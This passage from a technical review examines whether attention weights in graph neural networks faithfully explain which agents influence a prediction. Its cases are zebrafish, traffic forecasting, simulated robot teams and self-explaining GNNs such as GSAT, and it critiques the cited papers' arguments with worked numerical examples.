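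The weight alone still doesn't measure influence. Heras and colleagues built the network so that mirror-image situations give opposite pairwise terms. If a fish isn't turning, a neighbour directly ahead of it and swimming the same way is its own mirror image, so that neighbour's pairwise term must be 0.

Suppose the neighbour ahead has a weight of 0.5, and two others each have a weight of 0.25, with pairwise terms of 2 and −2. The output is 0. Removing the neighbour ahead leaves the output at 0, even though that neighbour has a large weight. Removing the neighbour whose pairwise term is 2 lowers the output to −0.67 and the probability of a right turn from 50% to 34%.

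For turns of 20 to 160 degrees, the simpler model was right about 85.2% of the time, almost as often as a network that combined the neighbours more freely (85.6%).

To validate the method, Heras and colleagues trained it on simulated fish that followed a known rule. A simulated fish turns away from any neighbour in an inner zone. If that zone is empty, it aligns with neighbours in a middle zone and moves towards those in an outer zone. The model recovered the zones, even when the researchers changed their size, shape or position. It also gave several times more weight to neighbours in the inner zone. This fits the rule, because a fish with a neighbour there ignores those in the other zones.

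They then estimated how many neighbours each fish was responding to:

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i \omega_i \log \omega_i\right)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the attention entropy, a measure of how evenly attention is spread. $N$ is 25 if all 25 weights are equal and close to 1 if one neighbour has nearly all the weight. In simulations with a maximum of 3 to 23 interacting neighbours, the average estimate matched the true average. The test was favourable because the network received each neighbour's rank by distance, which the simulation also used to decide who interacted. The count can also be correct when the model has found the wrong neighbours, since equal weights on 15 wrong fish would still give 15.

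No record of influence exists for the real fish, but Heras and colleagues ran a control in which they shifted each fish's track to a different time, so that the apparent neighbours couldn't have influenced the target. A model trained on these tracks was still right 70.3% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that used only the target's own movement. The shifted neighbours may have revealed where the tank walls were. Heras and colleagues take the gap between this 70% and the 85% reached with the unshifted tracks as evidence that their model mainly captures real interactions. But the control also shows that neighbours can help a prediction without affecting the target.

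Researchers can also learn more about who influences whom by training some of the animals. In *A study of transfer of information in animal collectives using deep learning tools*, Romero-Ferrero, Heras and colleagues (2023) taught some zebrafish to expect food near a light and studied how untrained fish followed them. Their model gave more weight to neighbours in front, especially fast ones. Only the trained fish had learned what the light meant, so the experimenters knew where the information started, but they didn't know which fish each follower was responding to.

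### Human labels in traffic

Nobody can replay a real traffic scene with one agent removed, so Roelofs and colleagues used human judgement to label the causal agents in their CausalAgents benchmark. Five people viewed each 20-second recording from a self-driving car and marked the agents that affected its driving. They also marked agents they were unsure about, and an agent counted as causal if any of the five marked it. Even so, only 13% of agents were causal on average. Of these causal agents, 24% were marked by only one person, so people often disagree about which agents have an influence.

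The labels can also record redundant influences that removing one agent at a time misses, such as two pedestrians who both block a car.

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted agents from the inputs of several forecasters and averaged the size of the change in error, whether the forecast got better or worse.

| Agents deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All causal agents | 0.145 m |
| An equal number of non-causal agents | 0.051 m |
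| All non-causal agents | 0.131 m |

Deleting agents labelled causal changed the forecasters' error nearly three times as much as deleting an equal number of non-causal ones, so the forecasters' behaviour partly matched the labels. Distance may explain some of this difference, because causal agents were 28 metres from the car on average, compared with 49 metres for all agents. But there were so many non-causal agents that deleting all of them changed the error almost as much as deleting all the causal ones.

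Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models use other agents to infer where vehicles can drive, even though the input includes a map. In some scenes, deleting non-causal agents led to forecasts that did not follow the road layout. The researchers also suspect overfitting and a lack of sparsely populated scenes in training. Randomly deleting stationary agents during training reduced one model's average change in error from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and made its forecasts more accurate.

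These tests examine forecasts, not attention weights, although some of the models use attention. They still matter for checking attention against human labels, because the forecasts depend partly on agents that people consider irrelevant. Attention weights that highlighted only the causal agents would therefore misrepresent the models.

### Running the scene again without an agent

*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* criticises the human labels for missing indirect influence. Suppose one pedestrian makes a second change course, and the second makes the target slow down. The first pedestrian affected the target, but Roelofs and colleagues didn't expect labellers to follow such chains. In a queue of cars, for example, they expected labellers to mark only the car directly in front.

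A simulator can measure indirect influence by running the same scene again without one agent. The paper does this with groups of 8 to 18 simulated pedestrians, and defines the causal effect of agent $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \lVert y - y_{-i} \rVert_2$$

where $y$ is the target's path in the original run, $y_{-i}$ is its path in the run without agent $i$, and the right-hand side is the average distance between them. An agent with a large effect is a direct cause if the target could see it at any time, and an indirect cause if the target never could. An agent with almost no effect is non-causal. However, the target often changed its path when more than two non-causal agents disappeared together, so even a perfect set of single-agent labels would miss some influences.

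Using these records, the paper finds that recent forecasters are already fairly robust to removing non-causal agents but have difficulty with indirect effects. It proposes training models so that removing an agent changes their internal representation of the scene more when the agent's causal effect is larger. A model trained this way on simulated scenes, and in the ordinary way on real pedestrian data, beat the baseline forecaster with only a quarter of the real data.

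The causal effects describe simulated paths, and the training method acts on the representation of the whole scene, so neither uses attention weights. But researchers could use the same simulations to test a GAT by comparing its attention weights with both the true causal effects and the changes in the trained model's predictions when agents are removed.

If researchers running such a test only delete the elderly pedestrian from the recording, the second pedestrian's change of course is still in it. A perfect forecaster could therefore still predict that the target will slow down, and the removal effect would be close to zero even though the true causal effect is large. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving the model the history from the second run, in which the elderly pedestrian was never present.

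## Multi-agent control policies and training for concentrated attention

In multi-agent control, a graph network chooses each agent's next action instead of forecasting it. The people who want to explain the network have often trained it themselves, so they can change the training to make attention a better explanation. Kailas and colleagues tried this on teams of simulated robots, partly because people in an earlier user study of multi-agent navigation wanted explanations to identify the critical agents and which others those agents affected.

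### Robots that cannot see each other

The experiments used three cooperative tasks and teams of three, four and five agents. In each task the agents could not see one another, so they had to communicate to do well.

- In blind navigation, each agent has to reach its own goal without hitting the others. It observes only its own position, velocity and goal.
- In blind passage, the team starts on one side of a wall, goes through a narrow gap and has to reach a destination on the other side in formation.
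- In blind discovery, the team searches for a landmark, and at least two agents must reach it at the same time. Each agent observes its own position and velocity, and whether the landmark is within range.

All the agents in a team share one policy with a single GATv2 layer, and each agent has an edge to every agent, including itself. These conditions favour attention. With one graph layer, no message is a mixture of several agents' observations. And because the agents are blind, one agent's position can affect another's decision only through the edge between them, which has an attention weight. (Velocity is a partial exception, because it may reflect an earlier swerve around a teammate.)

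Kailas and colleagues compared attention with GNNExplainer and GraphMask, using 50 simulated episodes (rollouts) per condition. After ordinary training, GNNExplainer had the best delta fidelity, attention came second and GraphMask last. On unfaithfulness, attention was slightly better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly worse in the other four. GraphMask was again the worst, and the researchers attribute this to its binary masks, which can't give an edge partial importance.

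Attention therefore did respectably without any special training, but these results gave no reason to prefer it to GNNExplainer.

### Penalising spread-out attention

Kailas and colleagues suspected that the ordinary attention weights were noisy, and thought that an agent should concentrate on the few teammates that matter most. They trained a second set of policies to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{PPO}}_t(\theta)+\lambda H(\alpha_t(\theta))\right], \qquad H(\alpha)=-\sum_j \alpha_j\log\alpha_j$$

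The first term is the loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for a policy with parameters $\theta$. $H$ is the attention entropy, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training penalises it. $\lambda$ was 10 for navigation and 50 for the other two tasks. With five agents, $H$ is 1.61 when every weight is 0.2, and 0.46 when one weight is 0.9 and the others are 0.025. The zebrafish study used the exponential of this entropy to count how many neighbours a fish was responding to. By that measure, the penalty pushes the count from five towards one.

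In the penalised policies, attention had the best delta fidelity and unfaithfulness scores. Its explanations became more necessary and more sufficient. GNNExplainer's results were mixed. GraphMask's explanations became more sufficient but less necessary, so its delta fidelity hardly changed.

The improvement for attention appeared across all the tasks and team sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the rollouts vary the agents' starting positions, not the training, and the paper doesn't describe repeated training runs. In the French electricity model and in QEANet, measured influences changed considerably when researchers retrained the same network.

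The scores are also averages over every time step. In navigation, two agents may influence each other only in the few steps before a near-collision. Attention could score well on average even if it misrepresented the policy during those steps, which an engineer would most want to understand.

### The distance between an explanation and its complement

Kailas and colleagues support the penalty with a theoretical argument. They treat the attention weights as an explanation graph in which the edge from $j$ to $i$ has strength $\alpha_{ij}$. In the complement, the same edge has strength $1-\alpha_{ij}$. They measure how different the two graphs are by adding up the differences over all edges:

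$$D(\alpha)=\sum_{i,j}\left|\alpha_{ij}-(1-\alpha_{ij})\right|=\sum_{i,j}\left|2\alpha_{ij}-1\right|$$

For a team of $N$ agents, $D$ is smallest, at $N^2-2N$, when attention is uniform, and largest, at $N^2$, when each agent puts all its weight on one agent. For five agents, these values are 15 and 25. Entropy is highest when attention is uniform and lowest when it is fully concentrated, so they conclude that minimising entropy widens the separation between the explanation and its complement. They expect this to improve both kinds of fidelity.

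The two ends of the scale are right, but the conclusion doesn't hold in between. If none of an agent's weights exceeds one half, each term $|2\alpha_{ij}-1|$ equals $1-2\alpha_{ij}$, so the agent's row of the sum is $N-2$ however the weights are divided. If the largest weight $a$ exceeds one half, the row is $N-2+2(2a-1)$. The distance therefore depends only on each agent's largest weight, and only when that weight exceeds one half. The table shows four ways an agent in a team of five could divide its attention.

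| Attention weights | Entropy | Row distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.61 | 3 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5 |

Moving from the second row to the third lowers the entropy but also returns the distance to its minimum. Kailas and colleagues noticed that the distance has no gradient near uniform attention, so they minimise entropy instead of maximising the distance directly. But the distance is flat for every set of weights with no majority, not just those near uniform.

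A weaker version of the argument holds. If an agent's attention entropy is below log 2 (about 0.69), one weight must exceed one half, so the distance must be above its minimum. The penalty will therefore increase the distance if it pushes entropy low enough. The paper doesn't give the policies' final attention entropies, so we can't tell whether it did so here.

### From weights to outputs

Even a large distance is a fact about the weights, and faithfulness concerns the output. For one agent with weight $a$ and message $v$, let $\bar{y}$ be the weighted average of the other messages. If we delete edges outright and let softmax rescale the rest, keeping only this agent shifts the layer's output by $(1-a)\lVert v-\bar{y}\rVert$, and removing it shifts the output by $a\lVert v-\bar{y}\rVert$. The delta fidelity of this agent as an explanation, measured at the layer's output, is therefore

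$$(2a-1)\,\lVert v-\bar{y}\rVert$$

The first factor also appears in the distance, so the theoretical argument is partly right. Once an agent has most of the weight, giving it more raises its delta fidelity if the messages stay the same. But the second factor depends on the messages and can't be calculated from the weights alone. This is why A's delta fidelity is 0 in the three-agent example, despite its weight of 0.6.

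Concentrated attention can still rank agents wrongly. Suppose the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and the messages are 2, 1 and 3. Removing the first agent leaves the output at 2, while removing either of the others shifts it by about 0.05. The wrong ranking matters less here because the agents with small weights have small effects.

If the test uses attention as a soft mask, concentrating attention can also raise the score by itself. Suppose five agents all send the message 1, so that removing any one of them leaves the output unchanged however attention is distributed. With uniform attention, the output is 0.2 under the explanation and 0.8 under the complement, so delta fidelity is −0.6. With all the attention on one agent, the outputs are 1 and 0, so delta fidelity is 1, the best possible score in this example.

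Some of the improvement that Kailas and colleagues measured could have arisen this way, depending on how their code applies the masks. Real policies presumably send more varied messages, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A more direct test would delete one edge at a time before the softmax and compare the removal effects with the attention weights. It would also compare attention and GraphMask more fairly, because both would have to choose whole edges.

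An agent could also satisfy the penalty on attention entropy by attending almost entirely to itself, because each agent counts as one of its own neighbours. In blind navigation, an agent can reach its goal using only its own observations and needs the others only to avoid collisions. An attention map with nearly all the weight on the agent itself might be faithful, but it would do little to show which teammate mattered most. Reporting the self-weight separately would show how often this happens.

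### The effect on task performance

Kailas and colleagues report "little to no" degradation in task performance. This is accurate for navigation, where the average reward fell by at most 2%, but performance in the other tasks changed more. Each cell below gives the result for the ordinary policy, then the penalised one.

| Task and team size | Reward | Success rate | Episodes without collisions between agents | Steps to finish |
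|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, 3 | 54.5 / 55.6 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.30 / 0.69 | 45 / 49 |
| Passage, 4 | 44.5 / 32.1 | 0.69 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.32 | 120 / 120 |
| Passage, 5 | 37.9 / 33.2 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.11 / 0.22 | 85 / 100 |
| Discovery, 3 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.87 | – | 112 / 145 |
| Discovery, 4 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.95 | – | 95 / 135 |
| Discovery, 5 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.95 | – | 113 / 109 |

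In the four-agent passage task, with the penalty, reward fell by 28% and the share of episodes without collisions between agents fell from 58% to 32%. The success rate, meaning the share of agents that reach their goals, rose from 69% to 100%. Whether the result is worse overall depends on how much harm collisions do, which could be a lot for real robots.

The three-agent team, by contrast, had far fewer collisions under the penalty. In discovery, teams of three and four took 29% and 42% longer to find the landmark, but the time varied so much between episodes that these differences could be due to chance. The penalty seems to change how policies behave, at least in the passage task, but it doesn't seem to make them consistently worse.

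The paper gives only one penalty strength per task, so it is hard to tell how much stronger the penalty could be before performance suffers. The penalty may even help early in training. In three-agent navigation, the penalised policy had a success rate of 0.75 when training was 20% complete, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary policy. The two were about equal by the halfway point.

### A new policy with new weights

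The penalty produces a second policy with different parameters, different attention and, in some tasks, noticeably different behaviour. Even if attention is faithful in the second policy, we can't infer whether it was faithful in the original. FGAI's modified attention has a similar limitation.

This matters to an engineer who wants to know why two robots running an existing policy collided last week. Training a penalised copy of that policy and reading its attention weights would explain only the copy. If the team is willing to deploy the penalised policy instead, its attention weights become relevant, and the results of Kailas and colleagues are a good reason to consider it.

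The penalty may also hide teammates that could influence the policy. Suppose two agents send equally useful warnings about the same gap, and a policy without the penalty divides its attention between them. With the penalty, training favours attending to only one. The attention map may then correctly show which agent the policy used, but not that it would have used the other if the first had been absent.

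Changing the team size weakens the effect of the penalty. Kailas and colleagues tested navigation policies, without further training, on teams with up to three more agents than in training. As the teams grew, attention lost its lead over GNNExplainer, and either method could perform better. Kailas and colleagues suggest that the policies had learned to concentrate attention only for the original team size.

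Softmax alone would produce some of this. If one agent's score is 3 higher than everyone else's, its weight is 0.83 in a team of five but 0.74 in a team of eight. The penalised policies often performed at least as well as the ordinary ones in larger teams. For example, policies trained with five agents and tested with eight had success rates of 0.45 with the penalty and 0.20 without it.

Fidelity and unfaithfulness measure the change in the action at one time step. A small change repeated over 50 steps could move a robot into a teammate's path, while a large change lasting one step might have no consequences. Because the agents are simulated, researchers could also rerun a whole episode without an edge and measure the effect on collisions or reward, although this effect would include the other agents' reactions.

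### Attention with exact zeros

Entropy is only one way to concentrate attention. Many graph networks that produce their own explanations instead penalise the total size of the mask, the numbers they give to the edges. This penalty doesn't work on softmax weights, because their total is fixed.

Another option is to replace softmax with a function that can return exact zeros. Sparsemax, for example, subtracts a common threshold from the scores and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights sum to one. For the car, cyclist and van in the first worked example, whose scores were 1, 2 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 0, 1 and 0.

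A weight of exactly zero is easier to interpret than a small one. In a single layer, removing an agent with zero weight changes neither the output nor the other agents' weights, whatever its message contains. But such an agent could affect the output if it moved and its score rose above the threshold for a non-zero weight. The non-zero weights still don't reflect what the messages contain.

### Random edges in GSAT

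Kailas and colleagues also mention treating each attention weight as a probability and sampling whether to keep the edge. Miao, Liu and Li (2022) had already built a graph network around this idea in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. In their method, GSAT, the network gives each edge a probability $p$. On every training pass, it keeps each edge with probability $p$ and predicts from the edges that remain. The probabilities don't have to sum to one, so neighbours don't compete for a fixed total.

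Training adds a penalty for each edge:

$$p\log\frac{p}{r}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

The penalty is zero when $p=r$, and Miao and colleagues usually set $r$ to 0.7. The penalty is then 0.36 for an edge that is always kept and 1.20 for one that is always dropped. If an edge is irrelevant to the prediction, nothing outweighs the penalty, so $p$ drifts towards 0.7. If the prediction depends on the edge, dropping it 30% of the time makes the prediction worse, so training raises $p$ towards 1. The explanation ranks edges by $p$.

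GSAT therefore works in nearly the opposite way to the entropy penalty, because it doesn't push most weights to be small or favour a short list of neighbours. Miao and colleagues found that setting $r$ close to 0, which favours few edges, often made the explanations worse or less stable. Their penalty also did better than a standard one that shrinks the mask. They argue that the relevant part of a graph can vary in size. This applies to agents as well, since a driver may have one car to watch on a quiet road and six at a busy junction.

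The tests compared the explanations with planted or labelled patterns. On BA-2Motifs, where one of two planted shapes determines a graph's label, GSAT separated the planted edges from the others with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.93 for GraphMask and 0.67 for GNNExplainer. These are good results, but they measure how well the explanations match those patterns, not how well they match how removing edges changes the prediction.

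Miao and colleagues also tested the method without the random sampling. On a benchmark with a misleading correlation in the training data, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.60. They take this as a sign that ordinary attention, as in a GAT, may not give good explanations. The evidence is indirect, because the version they tested still weighted each edge independently instead of using softmax. With a different underlying network, the AUROC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80.

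### Later criticism of built-in explanations

Azzolin and colleagues showed that training a network to produce its own explanations doesn't guarantee that those explanations are faithful. For example, a network could use an irrelevant edge to encode its answer.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* that if the weights are probabilities of keeping edges, the prediction should be the average over the random graphs those probabilities generate. Running the network once on a graph with fractional edges generally gives a different answer. Suppose a policy brakes if either of two pedestrians is present, and each edge has a probability of one half. It should brake in 75% of the sampled graphs, but a single run with two half-strength edges could give almost any result. The paper's alternative network, which approximates the average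 better, improved both explanations and predictions by up to 10% on 12 benchmarks.

Researchers also disagree about how concise an explanation should be. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained from different random seeds give inconsistent explanations. They blame weak penalties, which leave unnecessary edges in the explanation.

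Strong penalties can also lower accuracy and make the scores of important edges less stable. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, increased the size penalty on one network until its accuracy on BA-2Motifs fell from about 95–97% to 81%. They measured each edge's stability by rerunning the network on the graph weighted by the network's own explanation. Under weak penalties, the planted edges kept their scores, while the scores of some unimportant edges changed. Under the strongest penalty, the planted edges' scores also began to depend on changes to the surrounding edges.

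This second-run test would provide little evidence about the policies of Kailas and colleagues. In a single GATv2 layer, deleting some edges can't change how the remaining agents rank by attention, so the ranking would pass even if it were unfaithful.

Tai and colleagues also compared GSAT with a version of attention they label GAT. Its weights evidently don't sum to one, since they average 0.89 on one dataset of molecules. On that dataset, GSAT matched the labelled explanations better (AUROC of 0.99 compared with 0.92), but GAT was more sufficient (negative fidelity of 0.37% compared with 1.11%). When they lowered the scores of unstable edges, its AUROC rose slightly but its negative fidelity worsened to 1.22%, so an explanation can become more plausible while becoming less sufficient.

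Some predictions may not have a sparse explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) includes a task that can be solved with a simple rule about the number of nodes in the graph. When training demanded very sparse explanations, GSAT's prediction score was only 70 out of 100, while a version with an extra channel for such simple rules scored 99. Similarly, a robot that slows down in a crowded area is responding to how many agents are nearby, so training it to attend to one of them could make it worse at judging the crowd.

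These later studies mostly classified molecules and synthetic graphs, so they don't show how often the same failures occur in control policies. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* shuffles each explanation and scores it again, a check that would be easy to repeat on a team of robots. On two benchmarks, the shuffled explanations had faithfulness scores 42% and 78% as high as those of GSAT's original explanations. For a penalised policy, researchers should use a randomly chosen teammate as the shuffled explanation and delete that teammate's edge before the softmax. Otherwise the soft mask would automatically favour the real attention weights.
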